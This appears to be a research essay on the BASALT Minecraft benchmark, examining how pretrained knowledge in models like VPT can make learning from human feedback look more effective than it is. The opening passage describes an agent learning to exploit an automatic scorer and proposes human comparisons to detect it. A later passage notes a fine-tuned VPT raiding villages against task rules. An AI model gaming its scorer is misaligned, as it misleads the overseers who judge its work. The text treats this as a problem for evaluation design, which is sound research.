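BEDD's guidelines let researchers use an automatic scorer during development but require human judges to decide the final results. Researchers could also use human judges to find out when a scorer stops being reliable. They would train an agent on the scorer's output and periodically ask people to compare versions of the agent. If the automatic score kept rising while people stopped preferring the newer versions, the agent would have begun to exploit the scorer.

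People might like the final agent even if they had taught it nothing. It could have learned its goal from information already in a language model about how people usually play, like the agent that learned NetHack from Llama 2's preferences. To test whether an agent can learn from a particular person, researchers would need someone who wants something unusual, such as a house that deliberately clashes with its village.

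## Models that already know the world and its usual goals

BASALT's organisers wanted an environment that would not reveal the goal. But a model trained on Minecraft videos, or on the large amount of web text about the game, already has some information about what the goal is likely to be. Its training data show what players usually do in a village with fences and wheat, so it may start building an animal pen before anyone gives it feedback. The game still allows any number of goals, but the model treats some as more likely than others.

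The cause is Minecraft's popularity, which the organisers counted as an advantage. In 2021 Shah listed two benefits: Minecraft experts are easy to hire, and YouTube has enough videos of the game to try a "GPT-3 for Minecraft", a model that learns from recorded play as GPT-3 learned from text. OpenAI released such a model, VPT, the following year. Shah commented that this was exactly the approach on the list, and was even more optimistic about Minecraft as a testbed after seeing the results.

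### What VPT picked up from videos

The choice of videos shaped VPT's behavior. Baker and colleagues searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They wanted only footage of survival mode, in which players start with nothing and must gather or make everything they use, without overlays such as channel logos or the player's face. Contractors labeled 8,800 images as clean or unclean by these criteria, and a model trained on those labels filtered the videos, leaving about 70,000 hours.

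In hour-long games, without being given a task, VPT chopped down trees, made planks and crafting tables, hunted animals, killed zombies, turned flowers into dye and took rare items from village chests. VPT was trained by behavioural cloning. Baker and colleagues point out that this requires a model to infer a player's intent from earlier frames, because the player's next action depends on that intent. When a scene resembles many of its training videos, VPT will tend to do what the players in those videos did next.

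These habits were weak at first. VPT averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After Baker and colleagues trained it to imitate recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make wooden and stone tools. Longer pretraining kept improving the results of this second stage, even after VPT's unprompted play had stopped improving. Pretraining had evidently left tendencies that an ordinary test of VPT would have missed.

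Some of these habits conflict with BASALT's instructions. The version trained on house-building raided villages more often than the original did, but the pen and house tasks forbid harming the village. Prior knowledge can therefore help a model complete a task while making it more likely to break the task's restrictions.

VPT also could not take instructions. In preliminary experiments, Baker and colleagues also trained versions of it on the videos' captions, which made those versions weakly steerable. Later agents follow instructions in words, so a person can use a short phrase to select one of the many goals the agents have already encountered.

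### What the 2022 entries gained

The organisers changed what the competition tested by giving every team VPT. Milani and colleagues describe the 2022 contest as one about fine-tuning, in which entrants had to redirect a model that already had general abilities. Besides VPT, teams could include only 30 megabytes of data and public models. All the teams therefore had access to much the same prior knowledge, so it is less likely to explain the differences between them.

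They did not all use VPT in the same way, however. GoUp's agent used it to move around, and so inherited some of VPT's usual behaviour. UniTeam used VPT only to compare situations, and voggite used it only to convert the demonstrations into lists of numbers for a small new policy. These two approaches use VPT's ability to recognise situations without copying its behaviour, so they probably carry over less of players' usual goals.

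The leaderboard does not include VPT without demonstrations or feedback. The cloning baseline scored 1.03 points more than the random agent, but it had also learned from more than 600 hours of the organisers' demonstrations across the four tasks, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from pretraining. Running an unmodified VPT in the same worlds would have helped to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the demonstrations.

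### Realistic knowledge or a leak

There is a good case for letting agents use what they already know. Someone who hires a builder does not expect to explain what a door is for. An assistant that already understands houses needs feedback only on the details, and people will mostly use such assistants. Where an agent's knowledge came from hardly matters if the aim is to test whether it does what people want.

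What a model learned in pretraining can make it hard to tell whether a method of learning from feedback works. Two teams could train the same pretrained model, one with a good method and one with a useless one, and both might end up with an agent that builds a sensible animal pen. A researcher who looked only at the pens would credit both methods with an ability that came from pretraining.

The earlier test for leakage was whether the source of information would be different if people wanted something else. For VPT, the result depends on which people are meant. VPT would have learned different habits if Minecraft players in general had different goals, so its habits are evidence of what players want. But it would be the same whether the person giving feedback wanted a house that matches the village or one that clashes with it, so the prior is a leak in an experiment on learning from that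 person.

A simple calculation shows how much a prior can hide. Suppose the person wants either a usual goal or an unusual one, and the agent starts out 95 percent sure of the usual one, which is odds of 19 to 1. The person then makes n comparisons, and each answer is three times as probable under the person's real goal as under the other. By Bayes' rule,

odds on the real goal after feedback = odds before feedback × 3ⁿ

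| Comparisons | Agent's confidence in the real goal, if it is the usual one | Agent's confidence in the real goal, if it is the unusual one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 98% | 14% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 59% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The comparisons are equally informative in both cases. If researchers test only the usual goal, the agent is right from the start, so even a good method can add almost nothing. With the unusual goal, nearly all of the final confidence comes from the feedback. Neural networks may not update this neatly, but the calculation shows why a popular task is a weak test of learning from feedback.

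Researchers have measured a similar effect in language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when only correct answers were rewarded. If the untrained model is set as zero, the measure L from earlier would be about 0.74. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so training must have brought out something the model could already do. This may have been its habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues found that its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without, and that training raised the share with code from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Random rewards often failed to help models from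 other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the explanation as an open question, partly because the Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model.

### Should a Minecraft test include Minecraft feedback?

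Shah had suggested that later versions of BASALT could put agents on public multiplayer servers, where they would help players with large projects and respect each server's customs. In an online discussion, Yonatan Cale asked whether those agents would receive examples of good and bad behaviour in Minecraft. Cale thought that this would spoil the test. If an agent has already had feedback on Minecraft's norms, following them does not show that it can apply what it learned elsewhere to a new setting.

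Cale proposed training an agent in Minecraft only on definite outcomes, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one area. These goals require skill at the game but little understanding of people. The agent would get no feedback on whether a waterfall is pretty, whether a house would suit a typical person or whether other players are having fun. Researchers could then see how the agent treats people when nobody has taught it how in this game.

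Rohin Shah replied that people have to communicate what they want somehow, and that AI systems did not yet seem able to understand this without some Minecraft-specific training. Shah also doubted that such training would divide neatly into teaching an agent to play and teaching it what people want. Human feedback, a central method for BASALT, does both.

BASALT tests whether people can teach an agent a new goal, which requires communicating that goal. Cale wanted to test whether respect for people's wishes, learned in one setting, extends to another. Feedback about waterfalls is therefore essential to BASALT, but it would contaminate Cale's test.

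Cale's design also has a leak, because it excludes feedback about Minecraft's norms but not pretraining on them. A model trained on web text has probably processed many complaints about players who wreck other people's buildings, so it might leave buildings alone because of those complaints rather than anything it learned about respecting people in general. A stricter version could state an invented custom once, such as never walking on blue blocks, and test whether the agent follows it when a shortcut crosses them.

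### What Minecraft agents can do now

Shah's practical objection has weakened, because general-purpose models can now do simple things in Minecraft without special training. *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that accept images as well as text. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 77.7 percent of single-step tasks but only 23.9 percent of tasks with two to four steps, in which the instructions left out some of what the agent had to do first, such as making a tool. Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what models can do now.

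Human reviewers attributed about 10 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures to mistaking the goal. The most common cause was getting lost or failing to reach a target. This fits the earlier evidence from BASALT that control is often a bigger obstacle than understanding the task, although the instructions here were about definite results, not beauty or style.

Agents trained extensively on games do better at short tasks. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that learned from more than 20,000 hours of play across many games, including a large amount of Minecraft. In *HISTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to plan the next subtask and a smaller model to carry it out with keyboard and mouse.

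| Source | Tasks | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Game-TARS* | Over 800 short tasks from the MCU benchmark | Outcomes chosen to be easy to verify | 72.0% on exploring and handling objects, about 55% on using menus, 66% on combat |
| Tang and colleagues | 20 tasks from MineStudio | Mining, killing, crafting or smelting the right thing | 85.0% |
| Tang and colleagues | 14 long tasks, given only as a final goal | Reaching the goal, such as making an iron pickaxe | 14.3% to 42.9%, depending on the type of task |
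| Ju and colleagues | 813 tasks with one to four steps | Rules about the agent's inventory and position and the objects nearby | 77.7% with one step, 23.9% with more |

These percentages can't be used to rank the agents because the tasks differ. The same agent, VPT, scored 6.0 percent on exploring and handling objects in *Game-TARS* and 10.1 percent on a similar category in another benchmark used by Tang and colleagues.

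The results are also weak evidence of how the same agents would do on BASALT, because they mostly concern definite outcomes, such as whether an agent has smelted iron. The large gap between GoUp and the human experts dates from 2022, and agents have improved so much at the underlying skills since then that we can't infer today's gap from it. One of those skills is knowing when to stop, which a BASALT agent needs in order to end the episode inside the cave. Tang and colleagues trained a small network on recordings of human play to recognise when a subtask is finished. It was right 86 percent of the time on a sample where half the subtasks were finished, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

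Two papers measured how much prior knowledge contributes. Tang and colleagues found that an extra stage of training on Minecraft concepts and what they look like raised their smaller model's success on the MineStudio tasks from 50.4 to 65.1 percent. In *Game-TARS*, adding recordings from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42 to 65 percent, and adding pictures, videos and records of other computer work raised it to 72 percent. The agents received instructions in every case, so most of the improvement probably came from knowing how to carry them out. Neither experiment separately measured the effect of knowing what players usually want.

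### The same model without feedback

The most obvious control is to run the pretrained model before it has received any feedback. For an agent that follows instructions, researchers would need to test three versions: one with no description of the task, one with the description alone, and one with both the description and the feedback. The difference in performance between the last two shows how much the feedback contributed.

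VPT's scores in the newer papers happen to come close to the first version. Since VPT cannot receive instructions, its 6.0 percent in *Game-TARS* suggests how often habit alone completes such a task. But VPT is a much weaker player than the newer agents, so testing it is a poor substitute for running each of them without instructions.

A fair test of feedback compares the trained agent with one given only a well-worded description of the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a language model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model before that training, when it is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that changing the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 percent over the standard prompt. If the description is badly worded, a researcher could mistake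 the effect of better wording for the effect of feedback.

Even a fair baseline can miss what pretraining contributed. VPT rarely made a crafting table until a little further training brought the skill out, so testing a copy without that training would not have revealed the skill. Researchers therefore also need the control suggested earlier for Playhouse, a copy that gets the same amount of training with the answers shuffled.

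Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards as a test of this kind. They trained OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. In one experiment, they replaced each maths question with random text fragments and rewarded the answers at random. When they kept the instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Training can apparently bring out an ability when only a few words identify the task, which is a reason to give the real and shuffled versions of a Minecraft agent exactly the same description.

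The best run is a misleading baseline because choosing it requires the correct answers. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained copies of OLMo 2 from two stages of its development on the same responses and random rewards. The later copy reached 80.0 percent in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier copy. In a Minecraft experiment, the average over all runs would be a fairer baseline, since picking the agent that happened to build the best pen would itself be a form of feedback.

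### Unusual goals, new rules and unfamiliar worlds

A more direct test is to train agents for opposite goals, as in the CartPole experiment, but with one usual and one unusual goal in each pair. Both goals should need the same skills. For example, an agent could learn to stop inside a cave or at its entrance, or to build a fence that keeps animals in a pen or out of a garden. If feedback teaches only the usual goal in each pair, the agent's success probably comes mostly from prior knowledge. In Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack experiments, changing the prompt altered some of the agent's goals much more than others, which may be a sign of this effect. The main results of the three newer Minecraft papers do not separate common goals from rare ones.

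Changing the rules of a game tests something slightly different, which is whether an agent relies on prior knowledge of how the game works. *Game-TARS* reports that its model tended to press keys out of habit. It might press the space bar to jump even when the instructions assigned jumping to the up arrow. Its training therefore reassigned keys at random and stated the new assignments in the instructions, so that the model could not rely on memory. Testers could do the same with Minecraft's mechanics, for instance by making cows follow carrots instead of wheat. An agent that kept holding out wheat would be relying on prior knowledge, but it might still have understood that people wanted an animal pen.

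Ju and colleagues excluded the same kind of knowledge from their benchmark. They used a language model to filter 3,382 Minecraft tasks, removing those that depend on peculiarities of the game, such as recipes that make no sense elsewhere, and 1,497 remained. The filter makes the benchmark a better test of general ability, but it doesn't remove tasks with goals that players usually pursue. Building a shelter before dark, for example, takes little special knowledge and is one of the first things most players do.

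An agent can rely less on what it already knows when it plays a game it has not trained on. *Game-TARS* reports tests of its agent in several such games and simulators. In two of four browser games, the agent's best score was higher than the best score from a group of at least four people who were also new to the games. But one of the four was a racing game and another was an endless running game, and an agent trained on hundreds of games needs little feedback to work out that it should move forward.

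Experiments in mathematics suggest that a test can use new problems and still be too familiar. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with calculations that had not leaked into its training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced little change or small, unstable gains, which suggests that the earlier result depended on problems the model had seen. Yet Mao and colleagues, using a different model, obtained large gains in some runs on newly generated problems. Those problems were new examples of a familiar type, and Minecraft's generated worlds are new in the same limited sense. A model trained on thousands of hours of play will have seen what people do in villages, though it will not have seen the particular village in a new world.
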